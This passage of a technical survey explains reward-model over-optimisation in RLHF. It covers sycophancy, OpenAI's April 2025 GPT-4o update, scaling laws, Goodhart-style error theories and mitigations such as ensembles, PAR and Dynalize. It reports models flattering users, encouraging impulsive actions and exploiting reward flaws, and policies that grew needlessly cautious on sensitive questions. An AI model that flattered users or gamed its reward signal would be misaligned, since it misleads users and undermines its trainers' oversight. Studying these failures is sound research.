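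These results count against preference training as the main source of sycophancy, but they fit the amplification theory, which predicts decreases as well as increases. The preferred replies in the training data also matched the models' internal representation of sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did, so the comparisons did favour sycophancy. The models learned from preferences through DPO and a variant of it, which may amplify a bias by a different amount than PPO would. Yang and colleagues also note that other language models wrote much of the data for the earlier, imitation stage. Those models had themselves been trained on preferences and may have passed on some of the effects.

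The answer may depend on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, even models that had only been pretrained gave it weight, and they gave it more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, the pretrained versions mostly kept it, while every version with further training dropped it more often. Yang and colleagues had found that pretrained versions often gave way, but they used increasingly forceful arguments instead of a bare objection.

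### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case involving direct feedback from users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

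OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter statement published days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

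A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 0.5 lower than correction and user ratings score it 0.7 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26, and training discourages agreement. With equal weights, the gap is −0.25 + 0.35 = +0.1, so a moderate shift in the weights alone makes training encourage agreement.

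OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the new reward signal's bias and was a poor way to detect it.

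The case also fits the amplification theory because ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own prompts, unlike the independent crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to favour a reply that shares it.

But the evidence is limited. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings judge one reply at a time, while the theory describes comparisons. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the user ratings but kept the other changes. Such an experiment would show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

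## How over-optimisation is measured and explained

The GPT-4o case shows only the end result of over-optimisation. To find when further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly during training. This is slow and expensive with human raters, because detecting small differences in quality requires rating many answers. Most measurements of over-optimisation therefore come from experiments in which a large reward model replaces the human raters.

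### A reward model in place of the raters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

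They then optimised the score of each small reward model in two ways, using PPO with the KL penalty set to zero and using best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward model scored the results but played no part in the optimisation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten replies, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Its top choice of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Its top choice of 30,000 was about a pothole and got a gold reward of 0.55, more than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the gold reward model also scores some replies oddly. Averaged over many prompts, the learned reward kept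 rising as the number of replies grew, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

Artificial labels remove careless answers and disagreements between raters, so any fall in the gold reward must come from the small reward model's failure to reproduce the large one. Training on human labels also introduces error from the gap between raters' answers and what people actually want, which this experiment can't measure.

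### Distance as a square root

Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. They plotted reward against d, the square root of the divergence.

The square root comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants with PPO and found that, for much of training, the learned reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL. They explain this by considering small changes to a policy. Suppose a policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and left earns 1 while right earns 0. Raising the probability of left to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the average reward and gives a divergence of 0.020 from the original policy. Raising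 it to 0.7 instead adds 0.2 and gives a divergence of 0.082. The gain in reward doubles while the divergence roughly quadruples, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

This argument assumes that the initial policy isn't already at a maximum of the reward and that the policy hasn't changed much. Bai and colleagues took the straight line in their data as a sign that the policy stayed close to the initial one for most of their training.

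### Two formulas for the rise and fall

With the initial policy's average gold reward set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

PPO: R = d(a − b ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly the gain disappears. Each method has its own values of a and b. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

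For PPO, the slope of the curve is a − b ln d − b. Setting it to zero gives ln d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At the peak, a − b ln d equals b, so the gain is b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain is 1.79. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b) = 12.2, a divergence of about 148. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before training.

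The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 that they had not used to choose it. The PPO formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried that avoid this problem either predicted results at larger distances less accurately or needed an extra coefficient. Neither formula is derived from a theory of why reward models fail.

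### What moves the peak

Larger reward models led to higher peaks. For PPO, the same value of *a* fitted all reward model sizes, while *b* decreased smoothly as the reward model grew. Because *b* appears inside an exponential, small changes in it have a large effect, as these illustrative values with *a* = 1 show.

| b | Peak at d | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
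| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data didn't help. Averaged over model sizes, the test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

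Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on the same reward model and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. It started out better and improved less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward. Because the comparison covers only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much larger policies. The researchers also warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

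### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the attainable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They derive it from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reference policy picks a reply without knowing these rewards.

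The first half of the proof limits what a divergence of K can achieve. For any quantity f, the average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the chosen reply's reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2), so

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

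The second half puts an upper limit on the gain from M comparisons. They involve at most 2M different replies, of which a fraction p is relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed that from picking the best of about 2pM random replies, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, this limit is 3.9σ for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ for a million.

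Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They rank a set of about √(2M) replies by comparing every pair, and the policy picks the highest-ranked reply from a random subset of about exp(K) of them. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

In their experiments, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label M pairs, with M between 600 and 300,000, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. They then fitted a constant plus a multiple of √log M to ten of these peaks. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a fit using √M and 57.1% for one using M. Across all three model sizes, the √log M fit explained at least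 97.0% of the variation with perfect labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

More data therefore brings strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. The measured gain can grow by a different factor because the fit includes a free constant.

The exact form is less certain than the high percentages suggest. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about as well, since the two curves are nearly parallel over this range. For the larger models, the square root fitted better when the labels were perfect. The search also stopped at a divergence of about 8.0, while log M reached 12.6. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, K would have been the limit beyond a few thousand comparisons, but the peaks kept rising, so either the relevant fraction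 p is small or the simple model is only roughly right.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed set of replies as an ideal KL-penalised policy would. They left policy training to future work, so there is no direct evidence yet that the law holds for PPO. The theory also does not explain the fall. In the model, a reward estimate that makes the best use of the data is right on average about whichever reply the policy picks, so extra divergence neither helps nor hurts.

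### When more optimisation starts to hurt

For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the average true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between true and learned reward across the replies the policy produces at that β. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward starts to fall when this covariance becomes negative, even if the two rewards were positively correlated at the start.

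Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A poor reply has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0, a good reply has 1 and 2, and an exploit, which the reward model overrates, has −1 and 3.

| 1/β | KL divergence | Poor | Good | Exploit | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 13% | 81% | 6% | 1.79 | 0.75 |
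| 4 | 3.3 | 0.2% | 64% | 35% | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 5.5 | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 2.80 | −0.61 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces poor replies with good ones. Once almost no poor replies are left, it can raise the learned reward further only by replacing good replies with ones that exploit flaws in that reward.

The curve can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every reply too high by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks the replies correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for methods such as best-of-n: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

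Their theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases does not hold for every bounded true reward. If replies at percentile u of the learned reward have a true reward of u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, the average under best-of-n rises to 0.55 at n = 3, falls to 0.45 at n = 30 and rises again to 0.58 at n = 100. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned reward rises.

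A curve can also be flat because training has stalled. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that policy-gradient training can stall near a bad reply whose learned reward is above the policy's starting average but below the best reply's. The true reward then rises more slowly, even though the reward model still ranks the best reply first.

### Random noise only slows the gain

The simplest explanation for the fall would be that optimisation selects replies whose learned reward is too high by chance. If a learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, the highest-scoring replies tend to have positive noise. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

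But this kind of error can't make the curve turn if both parts are normally distributed. With both averages at zero, replies with a learned reward of x have an average true reward of

x × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any increase in learned reward is real. If the noise has nine times the variance, a tenth is real. Gao and colleagues suggest that this effect explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the learned reward from the start, which their coefficient a reflects. Because the real fraction of the increase is always positive, the effect cannot explain why the gold reward later falls.

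### Rare, enormous errors

Noise can do more damage if its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a true reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the noise has an exponential distribution, selecting for a higher learned reward raises the average true reward to a plateau. If the noise follows a power law, the average rises and then drops back towards 0.5, its value without selection. With power-law noise, a learned reward of 50 comes almost entirely from the noise and indicates almost nothing about the reply's quality.

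When both distributions are power laws, the result depends on which one has the heavier tail. If the true reward has the heavier tail, extreme scores usually come from replies that really are excellent, and optimisation remains useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors also make a KL penalty fail. Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 in average learned reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 replies gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. If rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard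 deviation of 1, the inequality used by Aouad and colleagues would limit the gains at those divergences to 0.55 and 0.024.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the curves of Gao and colleagues, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and the distribution of scores was close to normal. On random text, a smaller reward model gave a similar result, but Starling's scores were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and OpenAI's reward models may have been different.

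A second reason to doubt independent noise of any kind is that, if the noise is independent of quality, selecting for a high score can't bring the average true reward below its starting value, because a better reply is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold. But Gao and colleagues' formulas fall below zero and keep falling. If real policies follow them that far, the errors must be related to the quality of the replies.

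### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Gao's results. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is exact except for replies with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it includes an error with a standard deviation of 2.

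Keeping only replies with a learned reward above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because replies with a true reward of 3 or more are so rare that most replies above the threshold are mediocre ones whose learned reward is too high by chance. At much higher thresholds, the average rises slowly towards 1.

The damage has no limit if the worst behaviour also has the heaviest-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, yet selection drives the true reward towards minus infinity. Their example is artificial, but a milder version is plausible for reward models if features such as length or confident wording raise the score but lower the quality once a policy overuses them.

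### Running out of harmless improvements

An error in the learned reward can stay the same throughout training and become harmful only later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. All the achievable combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat faces, and a policy's return is a linear function of the frequencies. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest until it reaches a face, then continues along that face.

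In a two-dimensional version, let x be the amount of useful detail in a reply and y the amount of padding. The learned reward is x + y, the true reward is 3x − y, and x can't exceed 1 because the useful detail runs out. Starting from zero, training increases x and y equally until both are 1, where both rewards are 2. After that only y can increase, and at y = 3 the learned reward is 4 but the true reward is back to 0.

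The reward model's error about padding was present throughout, but the gain in useful detail outweighed it at first. This account treats the true and learned rewards as directions, and the chance that true reward falls depends on the angle between them. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, which fits the finding that better reward models lead to less over-optimisation.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a learned reward makes the true reward fall in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended them to make learned rewards of varying accuracy. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage is weak evidence of how often RLHF goes wrong, because the errors of a trained reward model are not random and real language is much more complicated than these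 environments.

The geometry also predicts sharp corners where the policy reaches a new face, but the measured curves are smooth. Averaging over many prompts could smooth out the corners, since each prompt has its corner in a different place, but nobody has tested this on a language model.

### Replies that the comparisons hardly cover

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to behaviour outside the reward model's training data, such as answers far longer than any in the comparisons. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments failed this way.

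Best-of-n selects replies that are "outside the training data" only in the sense that they are extremely rare, because both they and the replies in the comparisons come from the initial policy. In the table above, the exploit makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's replies, so only about one comparison in 500 would include it. The best of 60,000 replies is rarer still. PPO can go further and produce text that the initial policy would almost never write.

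Bai and colleagues provide evidence that limited data partly causes over-optimisation. They split their human comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores. Both models had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so the gap must come from errors specific to the first model, which the policy had exploited. Larger reward models were more robust. The test needs no new human comparisons, but it can't detect errors that both halves of the data share, such as those caused by raters preferring answers that agree with them.

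In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the learned reward, even on new prompts, but this reward no longer matches what people want. The distinction is useful for the policy, but the reward model may well fail simply because it generalises poorly, as the experiment with two halves suggests.

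Of the explanations for the fall, poor coverage fits the measurements best. If it is the cause, more data and larger reward models should delay the fall, and both did. Poor coverage also accounts for errors that depend on quality, since few comparisons could have corrected the errors on unusual replies. The geometric account is compatible with poor coverage and explains why a long-standing error can start to matter late in training. None of the explanations shows why replies with large errors are so often bad rather than average, which Kwa and colleagues list as an open question.

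### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty prevents over-optimisation by training policies with penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, so its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. It also increased the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards.

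They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the drift from the initial policy, and this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

Bai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Their divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 means that the higher-scoring response has a 52.5% chance of being preferred. *DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty for training on mathematics, since a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from where it started. That method rewards correct final answers with a fixed rule instead of a reward model, so its success is not evidence that a policy trained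 on a learned reward can do without the penalty.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, also deteriorate when the policy moves far from the reference policy.

### Whether KL divergence measures optimisation

KL divergence works well for comparing runs of the same method but badly for comparing different methods, because PPO moves much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, by a factor of about ten in Lambert's summary of Gao's curves. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO needed a larger increase in learned reward to make the same early gains in gold reward, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

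The divergence counts every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the reward. If a policy starts every reply with a harmless phrase that the reference uses 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. Choosing the best of 270 replies gives the same divergence.

A single figure can also hide differences between kinds of prompt. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies answered any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy at the first sign of unhappiness. They concluded that these policies were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. No single divergence could therefore have marked the right point to stop training for both.

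For judging how far to trust a reward model, another measure has a clearer meaning. The chi-squared divergence of P from Q is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

The chi-squared divergence squares the new policy's probability of each reply, so it grows much more than KL divergence when a rare reply becomes common. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's replies is e, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error on the new policy's replies is at most e√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence of the new policy from the reference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence in this way to extend a guarantee about the reward model to a policy that has moved away from the reference.

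For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Going from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 raises the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10.0, but the largest possible average error rises from 22e to 173e. Actual errors may be far smaller, but these limits show that a policy can look close to the reference in KL divergence even when the reward model's accuracy on ordinary replies guarantees almost nothing about its accuracy on the policy's replies.

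## Limiting over-optimisation and testing reward models

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty acts much like stopping training early, so it can't be the only protection against over-optimisation. Researchers have also changed the reward that reaches the actor, the critic's targets, the measure of how far the policy has moved, and the preference comparisons. Some methods don't use a reward model.

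### Taking the lowest of several scores

If one reward model overrates a reply by mistake, others fitted to the same comparisons may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues therefore scored each reply with several reward models and combined the scores cautiously. They used either the lowest score as the reward, or the average minus a multiple of the variance of the scores. Suppose three reward models score three replies to the same prompt.

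| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Averaging the scores ranks the second reply above the good one because of a single large error, while taking the lowest score ranks that reply last. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the average also works, since it lowers the second reply's score to about 0.8 and leaves the good reply at 1.0. Neither rule helps with the third reply, because the models agree on it.

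When a gold reward model replaced the human raters, combining the ensemble's scores cautiously reduced over-optimisation, while plain averaging helped little. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles gave better protection when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed used for fitting. But the policies still found replies that every member overrated.

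Taking the lowest score also requires the members' scores to be on comparable scales. Comparisons leave an additive constant in each member's scores undetermined, so if one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', that member alone determines the minimum.

### Penalising unfamiliar features

Running several large reward models takes a lot of computation. AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), which Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead estimates the uncertainty of a single model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of the reply by a learned weight and adds up the results. Comparisons determine a feature's weight precisely only if the paired replies often differ in that feature.

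As a simplified example, suppose the squared differences between paired replies add up to 400 for one feature and 4 for another. The uncertainty of a feature's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is ten times as large for the second feature. AdvPO trains the policy on the lowest reward plausible given these uncertainties, so replies gain little from a feature that the comparisons have barely tested.

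This approach offers little protection against biases that the data support. Paired replies usually differ in length, so the reward model can learn that raters like long replies with very little uncertainty, and the penalty for length is then small.

### Limiting how much a high score is worth

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, keep the reward model but compress its scores. Their method, PAR (preference as reward), gives the policy a reward of

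1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r is the reply's score and r_ref is the score of a reference reply to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the new reply to the reference. Improving from level with the reference to 2 points above it raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but improving from 4 to 6 points above it adds only 0.016. The policy therefore gains little from pushing scores into the range where the reward model is least reliable.

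The limit also helps the critic, because a few very high scores can dominate its squared-error loss. If the final reward always lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25. In the experiments, the critic's loss was steadier than in plain PPO.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's, after correcting for reply length. They chose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) using a separate test set, so it can score lower in this table than the final policy.

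| Method | What it changes | Win rate at the end | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Nothing | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| ODIN | Scores length separately and leaves it out | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| WARM | Averages the parameters of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Minmax | Rescales rewards by the lowest and highest seen so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | Turns scores into predicted preferences | 70.8% | 69.4% |

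None of these methods clearly raised peak performance, but PAR kept the policy near its peak, so stopping training at the wrong moment would have done less harm. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two passes through the data, PAR's win rate held up, but WARM's and Minmax's fell. The researchers still expect any policy to exploit its reward model if training goes on long enough.

One of their theorems shows that the PAR reward produces the least noisy policy updates among all rewards with the same average for each reply. The comparison covers only versions of PAR with added random noise, so the theorem doesn't show that PAR is better than the raw score.

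GRPO, which has no critic, did not show the same collapse in their tests. They suggest that the lack of a critic made training more stable. However, GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which could have had the same effect, and the experiment does not test the two explanations separately.

### Penalties that change during training

A fixed formula can't account in advance for what a policy will exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that adds penalties during training. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, looks for questionable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list, and each penalty that applies lowers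 the policy's reward by 0.5. The system drops a penalty once the policy stops triggering it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO to reply to patients in counselling conversations and, separately, to write short stories. Quality declined after its peak both with and without the penalties, but it declined less with them. With the reward model alone, the counselling score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, although the learned reward kept rising. With the penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The story-writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without the penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them.

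The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the results in the method's favour. A different judge model gave the same ranking, but the benchmark still doesn't measure the opinions of patients or psychologists. The method can only react to a habit after it appears in the replies, and checking every reply requires extra computation.

### A shorter horizon for an uncertain critic

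*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the critic's targets instead. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and only ten comparisons per task. It fits several reward models to the comparisons and trains a separate Q-function on each. It then lowers the discount factor for the recorded steps on which the Q-functions disagree most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

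Suppose an action earns a reward of 0.5 and the critic predicts a value of 50 for the next state. The critic's target is 50 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 38 with a factor of 0.75, so the actor's update favours that action less.

Lowering the discount factor for uncertain actions is cautious only when values are positive. If the critic predicted −50 for the next state, this would raise the target from −49 to −37 and make the uncertain action look better. OPRIDE avoids the problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. But comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the designer has to choose a suitable zero point.

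On seven simulated robot-arm tasks with randomly chosen queries, the method averaged 58.1, compared with 45.8 for Preference Transformer, an earlier method with the same network architecture. Choosing the ten queries well raised the average to 83.5, so most of the total improvement came from better queries. If all the reward models share an error, the Q-functions may agree on a wrong value and the discount stays high. The agents also couldn't explore, so these results don't show how well the method works when exploration can lead an actor to errors in the reward model.

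### Limiting where the policy goes

A KL penalty on an agent's actions can be a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors and then spends 1,000 steps in the room behind the one it chose. If training raises the probability of choosing the second door from 1% to 99%, the robot will usually end up in a different room, but the KL divergence is only 4.5, or 0.0045 per step. If training instead left the door probabilities unchanged but shifted a harmless 50–50 choice at every step to 80–20, the divergence would be 0.19 per step, over 40 times as large.

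Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead limit how much the policy changes the frequency of different states and actions. They measure this change with the chi-squared divergence, because it gives a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the reference policy's behaviour, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The learned reward is then ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of χ² in the frequencies can raise the average error by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Therefore

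true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

If the correlation is 0.6 and the learned reward rises by 0.45, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.08 when the divergence is 0.25, but could fall by as much as 0.58 when the divergence is 1. The same increase in learned reward is therefore more trustworthy when the policy's behaviour has changed less.

In simulations that included traffic control and blood glucose management, limits on these frequencies prevented exploitation better than limits on action probabilities. But estimating the frequencies requires an additional network, and the correlation is unknown without access to the true reward. The guarantee also only compares the policy with the reference policy, so it is of little use if the reference policy is bad. For language models, the complete reply determines all the intermediate states, so the main change is to replace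 KL divergence with chi-squared divergence.

### New comparisons on current behaviour

All these remedies try to limit the damage from an inaccurate reward model, but asking raters to compare the policy's latest replies can make the reward model itself more accurate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy with PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

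They varied three design choices.

- Data: the reward model trained on the latest comparisons only, on a sample of all comparisons with a fixed size, or on all of them together. Using all of them worked best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200.
- Reward: the policy trained on the latest reward model or on a combination of all the models so far. With the smaller reward models, combining them brought no clear benefit. With the larger ones, the average and the lowest score nearly matched the results of pooling all the data.
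- Starting policy: each round began from the original reference policy, from the policy of the previous round, or from a blend. Starting again from the original was the most reliable.

A policy that had over-optimised was hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's choices had become less random, so further training had little variety to learn from. Blended policies improved steadily but ended up worse than those that started from the original policy.

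The experiment also suggests that new comparisons help for reasons beyond the amount of data they add. In the fourth round, a reward model fitted only to the latest 1,000 instructions had no more data than the first round's model. Yet the policy trained on it kept a positive gold reward at KL divergences above 200, where the first round's policy had fallen below zero. Pooling may help less in practice, since 1,000 comparisons is a very small starting set. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth under every design.

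Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair a reward model after training. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, and in each new pair the preferred reply avoided the undesirable behaviours found with Dynalize. The policy trained on the new reward model still exploited it, mostly in different ways. This was a weaker remedy than a new round of comparisons, because the new labels came from the list of penalties and the old reward model's own scores. Still, the result shows that correcting known errors can leave many others.

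### Updating the reward model without new answers

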